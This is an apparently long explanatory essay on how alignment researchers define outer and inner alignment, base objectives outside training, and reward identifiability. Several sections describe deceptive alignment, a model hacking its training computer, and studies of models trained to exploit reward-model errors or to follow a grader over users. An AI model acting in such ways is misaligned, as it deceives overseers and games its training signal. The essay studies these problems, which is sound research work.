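$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{train}}}\big[r(x, \pi(x))\big], \qquad \pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} J_{\text{train}}(\pi).$$

Hubinger described outer alignment as the optimal policy π* being aligned with our true goals. Wentworth built on this by requiring all optimal policies to be aligned, since several may tie for the highest score. Training may produce a policy π̂ that behaves badly in deployment.

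- If J_train(π̂) equals J_train(π*), then π̂ is itself an optimal policy. An optimal policy is unaligned, so outer alignment has failed.
- If J_train(π̂) is lower than J_train(π*), a better policy existed and training did not find it, so the optimisation was imperfect.

If outer alignment holds, any remaining failure must result from imperfect optimisation. The proof does not depend on what is inside the policy, so it applies equally to a mesa-optimiser and to a network that follows simple rules.

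In the maze, the red-seeking agent gets the maximum score in training, so its behaviour at blue doors is an outer alignment failure. This is true even if the programmer wrote exactly the right reward function, because Wentworth judges the function and the training environment together. But if blue doors make up 0.1 per cent of the training distribution, the red-seeking agent scores 0.999 and the door-seeking agent scores 1. The red-seeking agent still has the same goal, but it is now a case of imperfect optimisation.

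The proof also leaves out sampling. If a training run draws 1,000 mazes from this second distribution, there is about a 37 per cent chance that none contains a blue door. Even an optimiser that finds a best possible policy for such a sample might return the red-seeking agent. In that case, optimisation was imperfect if the base objective is the score on the distribution, but perfect if it is the score on the dataset, which makes the failure one of outer alignment. Applying the proof to a real training run therefore requires first choosing between these two definitions.

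### Birth control, masturbation and greedy genes

Wentworth's examples come from evolution, with reproductive fitness in the ancestral environment as the objective. The simplest is a virus that spreads quickly among the rodents of one Pacific island and poorly on the mainland. A virus does not plan, so it has no inner optimiser, and it does poorly on the mainland only because fitness on the island was a poor guide to fitness elsewhere.

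Humans do plan, but Wentworth also classes their use of birth control as an outer alignment failure, because it comes from the difference between ancestral and modern fitness. Pills did not exist in the ancestral environment, so a disposition to want them did not reduce our ancestors' fitness. Even a human perfectly adapted to that environment might have had that disposition. This reverses the usual reading of the analogy, in which a couple who choose not to have children show how far a mesa-objective can depart from the base objective.

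Masturbation was already possible in the ancestral environment. Wentworth supposes that it wasted a little effort, but not enough for evolution to remove it quickly, and that a human closer to the optimum probably would not do it. On that assumption, it is an inner alignment failure, because human goals differed from ancestral fitness in the same environment where selection took place, and evolution had not finished optimising.

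A commenter questioned the biology, but was explicit about guessing. Sperm cells have a limited lifespan, so discarding old ones might improve the health of later children, and the commenter recalled research linking frequent ejaculation to less prostate cancer. If the guess were right, the behaviour would be part of the optimum and would no longer count as a failure by ancestral fitness. Applying Wentworth's test requires knowing what the best possible policy would have done, and nobody knows that for evolution. The best achievable training score for a large neural network is often just as hard to find out.

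Wentworth's clearest example of an inner problem is the greedy gene. In sexual reproduction, a child normally inherits one of a parent's two gene variants at random. Greedy variants raise their own odds of being inherited, so they can persist even if they make the organism somewhat less fit. They exploit a weakness in how evolution searches. A mesa-optimiser could in principle exploit gradient descent in the same way, by steering training towards parameters that score lower than others training might have reached.

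### Deceptive models

On Wentworth's analysis, deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while training can still change it, is usually an outer alignment failure. If the model gets the highest possible training score, the failure is outer because the objective gives that score to a system that will act against its designers. It can be an inner failure only if the model scored below the optimum and its deception led an imperfect optimiser to keep it.

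An agent that goes to corner A until training ends, and to corner B afterwards, gets a perfect training score. An optimiser that selects agents only by their training scores therefore cannot favour one that keeps going to corner A after training.

Hubinger classifies the same agent in the opposite way. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, written in response to this debate, deception is never an outer alignment problem. Hubinger explained in the comments on Wentworth's post that a deceptive model has to misbehave on some input, so it cannot be optimal over *all* inputs. One commenter objected that a model could give the correct output on every input and still do harm, for instance by hacking the computer that runs it. Hubinger replied that one can define the output to include such effects.

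Wentworth returned to the subject two days later in *Confucianism in AI Alignment* (2020), with the example of a company that chooses its managers using tests and simulated exercises. The tests have loopholes, and soon the people who do best are those who exploit them. Selecting only candidates too honest to cheat would not solve the problem, because honest people differ in their habits. Some will happen to work in ways that the tests overrate, and the company will go on promoting them.

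Likewise, a training score that would let a scheming mesa-optimiser through would also let through a network that has the same bad behaviour by accident, so removing the mesa-optimisers would not remove the behaviour. Rohin Shah, summarising the post for the Alignment Newsletter, concluded that researchers should fix the incentives and not merely exclude mesa-optimisers from the search. Wentworth allowed that mesa-optimisers might deserve special attention. Gradient descent does not try every setting of the parameters, so it matters how much of the parameter space misaligned optimisers occupy. They could also be more dangerous on average than networks that misbehave by accident.

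### Does this make every failure an outer one?

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Wentworth's post that the definition is too broad. Deployment always differs from training in some way, and no one can simulate every dangerous situation in advance. If any mistake in a new situation shows that the training objective was a bad proxy, then in practice every problem is an outer alignment problem. Ngo thought that even a problem that occurred in training would fit the definition, because one could always say the training data contained too few examples of it. In most plausible scenarios of harm from AI, the system also gains access to capabilities it did not have in training, so these scenarios resemble the example of birth control, which was not available while humans were evolving, rather than that of masturbation.

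Wentworth answered that training and deployment don't have to be identical for outer alignment, as long as the architecture can cope with the changes we care about. Some methods aim at this, such as learning the causal structure of a situation instead of just correlations.

This answer is hard to reconcile with the demand that *every* high-scoring system behave well. A commenter on the Confucianism post described a self-driving car that learns in a very good simulator with only tiny flaws, such as perfectly spherical drops splashing from puddles and snow that falls without turbulence. The car should not need a flawless simulator to learn to avoid lamp posts. But if the simulator differs from reality at all, some possible agent drives well in it and badly on the road. Another commenter imagined taking an outer-aligned system and attaching a 0 to each training input and a 1 to each deployment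 input. Outer alignment then fails, because "behave well whenever you see a 0" gets a perfect score.

One could weaken the "for all" in Wentworth's definition by limiting it to the policies that a given architecture can represent. That would exclude some of these strange agents. But it would also make outer alignment depend on the network's design as well as the reward and the data, which is far from what most people mean by choosing an objective.

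Ngo proposed keeping the older division, in which bad behaviour is an outer alignment problem if the training reward function, "or a natural generalisation of it", would have rewarded it highly. It is an inner alignment problem if a mesa-optimiser deliberately chose it to further its own goals. Any other bad behaviour is a failure of robustness, not alignment. Wentworth replied that the original argument still holds, because either the reward function rewarded the behaviour highly and outer alignment failed, or it did not and training failed to optimise.

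The second half of that reply does not follow. The reward function gives 0 for walking past a blue door to a red ball, but training may still have optimised perfectly on the red-door mazes, where that behaviour never came up. A low reward on an input shows a failure to optimise only if training optimised over that input. Ngo's definitions apply the reward function to inputs outside training, whereas Wentworth's proof does not. Ngo came close to saying this later in the thread, suggesting that Wentworth meant an objective function together with an environment, while Ngo meant the function alone.

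Hubinger confirmed that he too had meant the function alone. The expectation in the definition Wentworth had borrowed was supposed to be taken over all data, including deployment data, not just the training distribution. With that change, the red-seeking agent is no longer optimal, the reward function for doors is outer aligned, and the proof no longer classifies the agent's mistake as an outer alignment failure.

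### The lava gridworld

Shah raised a different problem with judging the reward function on the training distribution alone. The example comes from *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a paper on how a robot should interpret a reward function whose designer did not foresee everything. The designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a pot of gold and to prefer dirt paths on the way. She does not think of lava, so her reward function leaves it out. The robot later drives into lava and is destroyed.

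Shah made the reward function worse by having it give +100 for lava, which never appears in training. Two versions of Alice's code could differ only in the reward for lava, with +100 in one and −100 in the other. Each route on each training map would get the same reward from both versions. On the dataset reading, they therefore define the same base objective, and the +100 is not an error in that objective because it is not part of it.

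Under two tests from the thread, the reward function passes if it encourages good behaviour on the training distribution, and the model passes if it behaves well *according to the reward function*. A reward function that gives +100 for lava passes, because the training maps contain only dirt, grass and gold. A robot that walks into lava whenever it can also passes, because it is collecting the reward. The tests therefore count the robot as both outer and inner aligned even though it burns, a result that Shah said "seems bad".

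Wentworth's definition does not have this particular flaw. A policy that walks into lava is optimal on lava-free maps and disastrous in deployment, so under the definition this is an outer failure. But the same is true of the version with −100, because the lava-walking policy is optimal for it too on lava-free maps. Both programs therefore count as outer failures, although only one contains a mistake that Alice could find and correct by reading her code.

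Shah proposed keeping outer alignment as a matter of behaviour in training. Inner alignment, or robustness, would instead mean that the learned policy behaves well in deployment, by people's judgement rather than the reward function's score. The lava-walking robot fails this test. An advantage is that people can check outer alignment by watching the system in training, without reasoning about every situation that could arise. The drawback is that inner alignment no longer depends on the base objective, so assessing it would not require a definition of the base objective.

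### The revised formula

After these exchanges Wentworth added an update to the post. The root of the disagreement, it explained, was that Hubinger and Ngo counted generalisation errors as inner alignment failures even where no inner optimiser was involved, and left them out of outer alignment. Wentworth found this a reasonable way to divide things up, though with misleading names, and restated the core of the argument in their terms:

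$$\text{outer alignment} + \text{no generalisation error} + \text{full optimisation} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{alignment}.$$

Some of the earlier verdicts change. The red-seeking agent had a correct reward function and a perfect training score, so its mistake at the blue door is now a generalisation error, as is birth control. Greedy genes remain a failure of optimisation. The +100 for lava is an outer alignment failure if outer alignment covers situations outside training.

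Wentworth also concluded from the update that mesa-optimisers add a problem of their own only where they exploit flaws in the optimiser, because generalisation errors occur with or without them. Hubinger agreed that these errors occur without mesa-optimisers. But the conclusion is too strong. Wentworth had allowed that networks that search for plans might tend to make more harmful generalisation errors than other networks, and if they do, they are a problem even under a flawless optimiser.

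The revised formula also creates a problem for the definition that the proof began with. Calling the walk to the red ball an *error* requires a standard that applies in blue-door mazes, and expected reward over red-door mazes doesn't apply there. The reward function does, if it counts as part of the base objective even where training never used it.

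## If the base objective extends beyond the training data, what fixes its values there?

In his 2020 clarification of terms, Hubinger calls an agent robust if it does well on the base objective "even in deployment/off-distribution". This definition assumes that the base objective gives scores outside training, for instance in blue-door mazes. His definition of outer alignment in the same post also indicates which inputs count.

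### Perfect training and infinite data

By that definition, an objective is outer aligned if every model that does best on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" is intent aligned. Roughly, a model is intent aligned if it would do nothing people judge to be bad when it pursued the goal inferred from its behaviour without making mistakes.

"Infinite data" suggests endless draws from some distribution, and one commenter asked which distribution Hubinger meant. In the comments on *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, Shah read the phrase as covering all possible distributions, which would require designers to defend a reward function in every possible situation. Hubinger's footnote sets a weaker condition, that the model must have optimal loss on every data point it ever encounters. In reinforcement learning, this means the model must follow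 the best policy for the Markov decision process (MDP) it actually experiences. An MDP is a formal model of an environment, consisting of its states, the available actions, the probability of each next state, and the reward.

Let E be the set of inputs that the model ever receives, in training or in deployment. The condition is then

$$\pi(x) \in \arg\max_a r(x, a) \quad \text{for every } x \in E.$$

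This is the rule reading applied to a particular list of inputs. The list has no weights, so nobody has to choose a population. The red-seeking agent is not optimal if it walks past a single blue door in ten years of use, but it is as good as the door-seeking agent if it never meets one.

### Memorising the answers

Ngo pointed out that memorisation is enough to satisfy the condition, because any real model receives a finite number of inputs. A table that stored a route to the door for each of the 1,000 training mazes, and for each of the 40 mazes in which the agent will later work, would be optimal on all 1,040, however it performed in any other maze. Nobody could write this table in advance, but the definition covers every optimal model, however unlikely.

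Ngo asked whether Hubinger meant all the data points a model *could* encounter. Hubinger said no, because that would be stronger than necessary, and harder to define because it relies on a counterfactual. The definition requires only the best answer to each input the model actually gets. Another commenter thought this missed the point. Intuitively, a table of memorised answers isn't intent aligned, but every objective has such a table among its optimal models. If these tables never count as intent aligned, no objective can be outer aligned.

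Hubinger's reply works for the table's actual behaviour, because by assumption the table is never given a maze that it gets wrong. But the reply makes the verdict depend on which inputs an agent happens to receive. Suppose an agent goes to corner A, as its designers want, unless it sees a certain sign, in which case it goes to corner B. If nobody ever shows it the sign, it is optimal on every input in E. Hubinger's argument that a deceptive model can't be optimal works for this agent only if E includes inputs that the agent could have received but didn't, which is the counterfactual Hubinger wanted to avoid.

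### How common are blue doors?

Hubinger's condition treats each input separately. With an average score, the ranking of two agents can depend on the mix of training and deployment data. Suppose the red-seeking agent never gets lost, while the door-seeking agent reaches the door in 98 per cent of mazes of either kind. If a share q of all the mazes has blue doors, their average scores are

$$J_{\text{red}} = 1 - q, \qquad J_{\text{door}} = 0.98.$$

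The two are equal at q = 0.02, so the red-seeking agent is ahead until 2 per cent of the mazes have blue doors.

If 1,000 red-door training mazes are followed only by blue-door mazes, the door-seeking agent moves ahead at the 21st blue door, when the blue-door share of all mazes passes 2 per cent (20 out of 1,020 is 1.96 per cent, and 21 out of 1,021 is 2.06 per cent). After a million training mazes, it would move ahead at the 20,409th. If only 10 per cent of deployment mazes have blue doors, the agents are level after about 250 deployment mazes, and at 5 per cent after about 667. At 2 per cent or less, the door-seeking agent never catches up. Which agent is better by this average therefore depends on how long the owners keep using the agent, which the reward function does not determine.

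Hubinger's definition survives this objection because it concerns optimal models, and neither of these agents is optimal. An agent that reaches every door scores 1 for any q. In general, a policy that gives the best output on every input also maximises

$$\sum_x w(x)\, r(x, \pi(x))$$

for any weights w(x) that are zero or more. With perfect training, the mix no longer matters.

The reply depends on such a policy being available. If no network of a given size could find doors more than 98 per cent of the time, but one could find red things every time, then a different network would become the best available one at q = 0.02. Real networks have limited size and training, so a company comparing the models it could build still has to decide how much each kind of input counts.

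### One scan, two diagnoses

Even a perfectly trained network that reads medical images may be unable to give the best answer for every patient. Suppose the network uses an MRI scan to estimate the probability that a patient has a tumour, and its answer is scored with log loss. Two patients can have scans that look identical to the network although only one has a tumour. The best answer is 1 for that patient and 0 for the other, but the network has to give both the same answer. If each patient counts as a separate input, no policy meets Hubinger's condition.

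We could repair this by defining the best answer as the frequency of tumours among patients with that scan, which minimises average log loss, but that frequency depends on which patients we include. Suppose that 2 per cent of people with this scan have a tumour in a screening programme, and 40 per cent in a specialist clinic. If the training data contain 9,000 such scans from the programme and 1,000 from the clinic, they include 180 + 400 = 580 tumours, and the best answer is 5.8 per cent. If the clinic then uses the network on another 9,000 patients with this scan, the combined data contain 4,180 tumours in 19,000 scans, and the best answer rises to 22 per cent, even for a perfect model, because the mix of patients has changed.

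One can reply that the network should also be told where each scan comes from. The best answers are then 2 per cent and 40 per cent, whatever the mix of scans from the two sites. This solves the problem of the mix, but the clinic's 40 per cent is still a frequency in some group of patients, and next year's patients may differ. Adding more detail eventually makes every patient unique. The best answer is then always 0 or 1, and a table of memorised diagnoses is optimal again.

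Almost every prompt to a language model is like this scan. The same opening words can continue in many ways, as with the news report about a president at the White House. The log loss scores any prediction once the next word is known, but only a population of texts can determine which prediction was best before that.

### Where the reward function has no value

Another commenter asked how a changing world could be "the actual MDP" when an MDP's rules stay fixed. Hubinger answered that one can treat the changes as part of a more abstract state, but saw a more serious problem in the reward function, which might not be well defined over the whole world. Hubinger conceded that in such situations outer alignment "starts breaking down as a concept".

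The program that scores the maze agent takes a grid and a position on it. If engineers put the agent's network into a robot and send the robot into an office, there is no grid, so the program can't determine whether touching a cupboard, standing in an open doorway or arriving at a picture of a door counts as reaching a door. We can leave the base objective undefined in the office, in which case nobody can call the robot misaligned with it there. If we extend the function instead, somebody's choice of extension becomes part of the base objective. Ngo's "natural generalisation" of the training reward is one such extension, and it gives a definite answer only as far as people agree on what is natural.

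### Four sources of off-distribution scores

How much people have to add depends on where the training scores came from.

| Source | What one can query | What one has to imagine | A case that people could extend differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward code | Any state in the program's format | How to encode anything else | A new type of door that the program does not recognise |
| Learned reward model | Any input the network accepts | The ratings that people would have given | A fitness score for someone who starts using a wheelchair |
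| Human judges | Any case that an available judge can look at | The verdicts of absent or better-informed judges | A house of cards in a room that needs cleaning |
| Next-token labels | Any text that already exists | The rest of an unfinished text | A nurse's half-typed question |

*Reward code* is the firmest of these, because anyone can run it on a state that never came up in training. Matthew Barnett's forum post *Malign generalization without internal search* describes a simulated lunar lander whose landing pads are all red in training, although a pair of flags is what defines a pad. The lander could learn a few fixed rules for firing its thrusters based on where the red ground is, without doing any search. It might later steer competently into a red crater and miss a blue pad. If the reward program checks for flags, running it on the crater gives no reward, which fixes the base objective's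 value there.

The code does not always determine the base objective's values. Suppose the maze program stores red doors as tile type 3 and gives a reward of 1 when the agent stands on a type 3 tile. A colleague later adds blue doors as type 4. The program returns 0 at a blue door, so by the code as written the door-seeking agent does no better there than the red-seeking one. Two engineers who agree about every line of the program and every training score may still disagree about this 0. One may say that it is the true value of the base objective, and that the objective fails to match what the designers want. The other may call it a bug and insist that the objective was always to reach a door.

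A *learned reward model* is a network trained to predict people's ratings or choices. It returns a number for any input it accepts, but far from the ratings it learned from, that number depends on how the network happened to generalise. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a proposal for a network that would compute rewards from a user's goal and signals from the environment. For the goal "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. If the user starts using a wheelchair, the step count falls to almost nothing, but the network still returns a reward. A second network, trained on the same ratings from different starting parameters, might return a different one. On a strict rule reading, the network that the company used is right by definition, but someone who thinks the objective was the user's own ratings will say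 that it can be wrong.

The post *Explaining inner alignment to myself* explains how learning systems come to differ in such cases. In its example, an agent has learned to do as it is told, with exceptions. It should buy a stapler when a user asks, but not kill someone. One learning algorithm might predict similar rewards for similar actions, and another might predict similar rewards for similar outcomes. Ordering poison for a user who wants to kill a neighbour takes almost the same actions as ordering a stapler, but the outcome resembles the forbidden one. From the same feedback, the first algorithm would therefore predict a high reward for ordering the poison, and the second a low one.

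*Human judges* can assess things for which nobody has a formula. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, on training language models with human feedback, contrasts tasks that have a correct result, such as a maths answer or a passing test, with questions like which of two poems is better. A judge can read a new poem and give a verdict today, but we can only imagine what the same judge would have said during training or after a week's thought, or what a judge who understood work too difficult for the real one would say. Feedback also leaves open whether the score measures the judge's belief that the work is good or its actual quality. Usually, work that a judge approves is both believed to be good and really good. A convincing fake is only believed to be good, and people can disagree about whether the base objective gives it a high score.

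In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, the roboticist Anca Dragan recalls worrying about how a robot told to clean up a room would know to leave a beautiful house of cards alone. Dragan says concerns like this helped move researchers from writing reward functions to learning them from human feedback. The robot could ask the owner, who can answer without having foreseen the question, but another owner might answer differently.

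*Next-token labels* come with any existing text, even text written long after training. An unfinished prompt, such as the nurse's question about a drug dose, has no label for its next token until someone supplies a continuation, and the log loss formula works with any continuation.

### Do human values decide the right extension?

Barnett drew a broader conclusion in the post "Inner alignment requires making assumptions about human values", which Shah summarised in *The normative questions we should be asking for AI*, an issue of the Alignment Newsletter. Discussions of inner alignment usually assume that the outer objective is already aligned with what people want. Solving inner alignment then seems to require no thought about human values, only a method for making a system pursue an arbitrary objective.

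Barnett argues that this doesn't work because, in practice, the system gets data from the outer objective only on the training distribution, and those data don't uniquely identify the objective. The system therefore has to generalise "correctly" to new situations. Which generalisation is correct depends on human values, so a solution to inner alignment must depend on them too.

The premise about data is sound, but it supports the conclusion better for some of the four sources than for others. If the maze code gives a reward for doors of any colour, running it shows that blue doors count, without anyone consulting human values. What the agent lacks is information about a program. A training method that favoured rules about shape over rules about colour might produce the door-seeking agent, and someone who didn't care about doors could choose that method. In the house of cards case, there is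 no program to run, and the right answer depends on what the people who live there want. Barnett's argument is therefore strongest where human judgement supplies the base objective, or where the written objective doesn't cover the situation.

Shah agreed that some further information has to lead the system to the correct generalisation. This could be something like making the agent corrigible, meaning roughly that it lets people correct it and helps them do so. Shah added that whether this would rely on human "values" depends on what one means by the word. A corrigible agent might stop in front of a blue door and ask what to do. It would not need to know in advance how the objective should extend to blue doors, but whoever answered would have to decide that.

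### Many reward functions fit the same data

Barnett's premise has a mathematical counterpart. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied how much data can reveal about a reward function. A reward function is *partially identifiable* if several candidates remain even with unlimited data. They write R(s, a, s′) for the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a, and treat a data source as a function f that maps each reward function to the data it would produce. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from that source can distinguish R₁ from R₂. The paper's *invariance partition* of f groups together all reward functions that produce the same data.

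Whether the ambiguity matters depends on the use. Let g be the function that computes whatever one wants from a reward function, such as its best policy. The data are sufficient if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2) \quad \text{for all } R_1, R_2.$$

In the maze example, let f list the total reward of every possible route through the training mazes. The function that rewards reaching a door and the function that rewards reaching something red produce the same list, so they belong to the same group. If g gives the best routes in red-door mazes, the condition holds for these two functions. If g gives the best route in a maze with a blue door and a red ball, the condition fails, because the best route leads to the door under the first function and to the ball under the second. More data from the training mazes would not help, because f already covers every route through them.

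Skalse and colleagues proved exactly how much freedom such a list leaves. The total rewards of all possible routes from the starting states determine a reward function except for two kinds of change. One is a *mask*, which lets the reward take any value at all on moves that the agent can never reach, like those in front of a blue door. The other is *potential shaping*, which adds a term built from a number Φ(s) for each state:

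$$R_2(s, a, s') = R_1(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where γ is the discount on later rewards and Φ is zero at the start and at the end.

Potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment, so two objectives can assign quite different rewards to each step without conflicting. Suppose a route leads from the start to a corridor and then to a door, with γ = 0.9. Let R₁ give 0 for the first step and 1 for the second, and let R₂ be R₁ shaped by a potential Φ that is 1 in the corridor and 0 elsewhere. R₂ then gives 0.9 for the first step and 0 for the second, and the discounted total is 0.9 under both. An agent can't gain under R₂ by walking in and out of the corridor, because stepping back gives −1.

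Other data sources leave more dangerous gaps. An expert's behaviour depends on the *expected* reward of each action, so we can't infer from it how that reward is divided among the possible results. Suppose pushing a door opens it half the time and ends the episode either way. One reward function gives 1 if the door opens and 0 if it sticks, and another gives the reverse. Pushing has an expected reward of 0.5 under both. In a building where doors open nine times out of ten, the expected rewards are 0.9 and 0.1. A third function, which gives −125.125 for an open door and 126.125 for a stuck one, also has an expected reward of 0.5 in the first building, but −100 in the second.

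Skalse and colleagues proved a general version. Whatever expected rewards one assigns to the actions whose results have different probabilities in the new environment than in the old one, some reward function has those values there and still fits the old data perfectly. The result covers every data source that could be computed from the expected total reward of each action, including demonstrations by an expert who acts optimally. It requires that the reward can vary with the resulting state s′, and it doesn't apply to a programmer who can see the reward for each result, since the programmer would see different scores for an open door and a stuck one.

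The ambiguity is worse if one doesn't know how well the expert plans. Daniel Filan said in an interview with Shah on AXRP (2020) that someone who acts perfectly on one reward function is indistinguishable from someone who acts as badly as possible on the exact opposite function. Shah agreed that this is a problem without additional assumptions. A behavioural objective is ambiguous in the same way because it is inferred from behaviour alone.

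Data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. A single training maze with a blue door and a red ball would distinguish the two maze functions, though it would not show whether green doors count. Skalse and colleagues note that no guarantee is possible when the new environment has very different reachable states, and that the learned reward will then depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias.

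These theorems limit what someone can infer from data, but they don't make a written reward function any less definite. If the maze code gives 1 for a door of any colour, then on the rule reading that function alone in its group is the base objective, even though its score for a blue door never affected training. On the dataset reading, every function in the group defines the same base objective.

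## Does a score matter where it never affected training?

On the rule reading, the base objective includes scores that never affected training, such as the one for a blue door. One commenter in a forum debate about classifying alignment failures thought this made no sense. Even if engineers can work out what reward a model *would* have received, that reward had no influence on the model, so the commenter saw no reason to use it to judge what went wrong.

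### Identical updates

In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the agent tries a route a in a maze x, and training then changes the parameters as follows:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta \, r(x_t, a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta_t}(a_t \mid x_t).$$

Here π(a | x) is the probability that the agent takes route a in maze x. The gradient gives the direction to move the parameters to make that route more likely, and η sets the step size. The formula uses the reward function's value only for the route the agent tried.

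Let R_door be the reward for reaching a door and R_red the reward for reaching something red, which agree on every route through the 1,000 training mazes. Start one training run with each function, using the same initial parameters, the same order of mazes and the same random numbers. Both agents try the same first route and receive the same reward, so their parameters are still the same after the first update. This repeats until the last update, and the runs end with two identical files. (When training differentiates the loss itself, as in classifying pictures, the two losses must also have the same slope at the model's outputs.)

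Suppose the resulting agent heads for red balls. It is pseudo-aligned if the base objective is R_door and robustly aligned if it is R_red, and nobody could tell which it is by studying the file. An engineer could replace one function with the other after training, which would reverse the verdict without changing the agent.

According to the causal argument, scores on inputs outside training therefore cannot explain why the agent goes to the ball, and they should not define its failure either.

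The conclusion about explanation is well supported, and Ngo makes the same point in *Outer vs inner misalignment*. If nobody trains the policy further in the new environment, its misbehaviour there must come from the rewards it received earlier and from its inductive biases. It cannot depend on how anyone evaluates the reward function in the new environment. Ngo suggests asking how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. In the maze, no change to the rewards would favour the door-seeking agent, because the two agents take the same routes through every training maze and would earn the same under any reward for routes. The engineers would need different mazes or a different inductive bias.

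Good training scores are compatible with many different motivations. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists three predictions about powerful AI systems: that they will pursue reward for its own sake, follow a patchwork of habits reinforced by reward, or have some almost arbitrary long-term goal. An AI with any of these motivations could behave in ways that reinforcement learning scores highly. *You Are What You Eat* argues that alignment requires a scientific understanding of how data shape a network's internal structure, and of how that structure determines how the network generalises.

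However, whether a score affects training can depend on chance. If 0.1 per cent of the population has blue doors, R_door and R_red will produce the same agent in the 37 per cent of runs that draw none. In the other 63 per cent, the two functions can give different rewards and so produce different agents. A score's effect can also depend on what the agent does. A penalty of −100 for touching a switch has no effect in a run where the agent never touches it. An account that counts only scores that affected training therefore has to examine the record of each run, even if two runs used the same code.

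### When a model has beliefs about the score

A model can also learn about a score by reading. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 errors in learned reward models, such as giving recipes a higher score if they contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, using example answers and a simulated reward model that made those errors. They removed examples in which the model could have exploited any of the other five, and the simulated reward model neither rewarded nor penalised exploiting them.

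Reading the documents alone hardly changed how often the model behaved in the ways they described. After the later training, it exploited the 47 errors much more often and the five others more often. It also responded to errors it first read about in a prompt. In one example, the prompt included a news article reporting that reward models give higher scores to answers with code blocks, and the model put a needless code block into its answer to a question about solar panels.

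This result is consistent with the causal argument in its literal form. The model learned about the five errors from documents, and with the same documents, any two reward functions that agreed throughout training would still have produced the same model. But an explanation of the model's behaviour has to mention the score it *believed* reward models would give on inputs outside training. That belief was false, because the researchers had made the errors up.

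*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines reward-seeking by this kind of dependence. A model seeks reward to the degree that its behaviour would change if it had different beliefs about what its grader prefers. To alter those beliefs, the researchers trained models on invented documents in which two authorities have conflicting preferences, rather than stating the preferences in a prompt, which a capable model might recognise as a test. Intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, often followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers.

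For such models, what people write about a reward function may matter more off-distribution than the function's actual values.

### Matching an objective or generalising well

Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco and their co-authors study agents that keep their skills in new environments but pursue the wrong goal there. They distinguish two ways of dividing the alignment problem.

Hubinger and colleagues take the *objective-focused* approach. They start with a base objective that gives the right scores in every situation the model will meet, then ask whether the model pursues that objective, including off-distribution. They therefore need a score for the blue door.

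Koch, Langosco and their co-authors see several problems with describing a model by its objective. A behavioural objective is inferred from the model's actions by inverse reinforcement learning. If that method assumes the model always acts optimally, the objective merely redescribes what the model does. No model could then be bad at pursuing its own objective, and anyone who knew the objective would already know how the model acts everywhere, and so whether it is safe. If the method allows for mistakes, someone has to decide which actions are mistakes and which reflect strange preferences. A powerful system might also run on a complicated mixture of rules of thumb that no simple objective describes. Koch and colleagues still expect the approach to be useful if models turn out to plan with explicit goals that researchers can find and interpret.

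They credit the *generalisation-focused* approach to Rohin Shah, who had proposed a similar division in the debate over Wentworth's proof. It requires the behaviour we want on the training distribution and acceptable behaviour everywhere else, which means above all that the model never does anything catastrophic. A model's goals matter here only to the extent that they help predict its behaviour. The approach therefore covers deceptive models and networks that have no goals but competently bring about the wrong outcome by following rules of thumb.

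One reason for this division is the causal argument. Another is a practical one: developers can check how a model behaves in training. Shah strongly preferred the generalisation-focused approach, but noted that his preference was not independent evidence for it, because the description of the approach came partly from his own talks and comments.

One commenter asked how the approach would classify a model that hacks the computer it is training on and starts causing catastrophes over the internet. The model does this during training, so it isn't doing what we want on the training distribution. But if outer alignment meant only a high average score, the model could meet that definition, because with scores between 0 and 1, a single catastrophe in a million episodes lowers the average by at most one millionth. The requirement to avoid catastrophe therefore has to cover training inputs too.

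### The base objective's two roles

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, tried to combine the two approaches in one diagram and found that the base objective had two roles in the generalisation-focused part. During training, only its values on the training data matter. Demski saw this as an advantage, because designers would not have to get the objective right everywhere. Demski's earlier post *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* had already limited outer alignment to the training distribution for the generalisation-focused approach and suggested calling this "on-distribution alignment".

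But the diagram also contained *objective robustness*, which Demski had defined as agreement between the behavioural objective and the base objective even when the distribution changes. That depends on the base objective's values *off* the training distribution, so the approach still needed the scores it was supposed to do without. To generalise correctly, a model would need information about those scores, and with current methods the loss function can influence the model only through the training data.

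Demski saw two possible responses. One is to rely on plenty of data and suitable inductive biases to make the model generalise correctly. The other is to develop techniques that align the mesa-objective directly. These techniques would supply the missing information, but they assume that the model has a mesa-objective.

Shah doubted that mesa-objectives of the relevant kind would exist, and preferred to work on generalisation. Among his suggestions were a better theory of neural networks, training on inputs chosen to make the model fail, and tools for seeing how a model works. He also suggested training several models and acting only when they all agree. Suppose one of them is the door-seeking agent and another is the red-seeking agent. In a maze with a blue door and a red ball they disagree, so the system stops, and nobody has had to work out the reward for a blue door. (If every model seeks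 red things, they will agree to go to the ball.)

None of these methods guarantees that a system will try to do what people want in all situations. Shah thought a literal guarantee was unachievable, partly because it is hard to define "all situations" in a way that lets any learning method succeed.

### Acceptable behaviour

Demski concluded that the definition of objective robustness misrepresented Shah's view and redefined the term as "the behavioral objective generalizes acceptably". Shah agreed strongly. The new definition doesn't mention the base objective, which now serves only to shape the model in training.

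Demski deliberately left "acceptable" open, but gave two conditions that a definition should meet. Doing well on average in training and acceptably everywhere should be enough for us to be happy with a model, and generalising acceptably should be easier than generalising exactly correctly.

Requiring only acceptable generalisation is a weaker aim than that of the objective-focused approach, because it means that a system does nothing terrible, but not that it robustly pursues good goals. A robot that stopped in front of every blue door for ten years could meet this standard, though it might be of little use to its owners. Demski found the weaker aim very reasonable.

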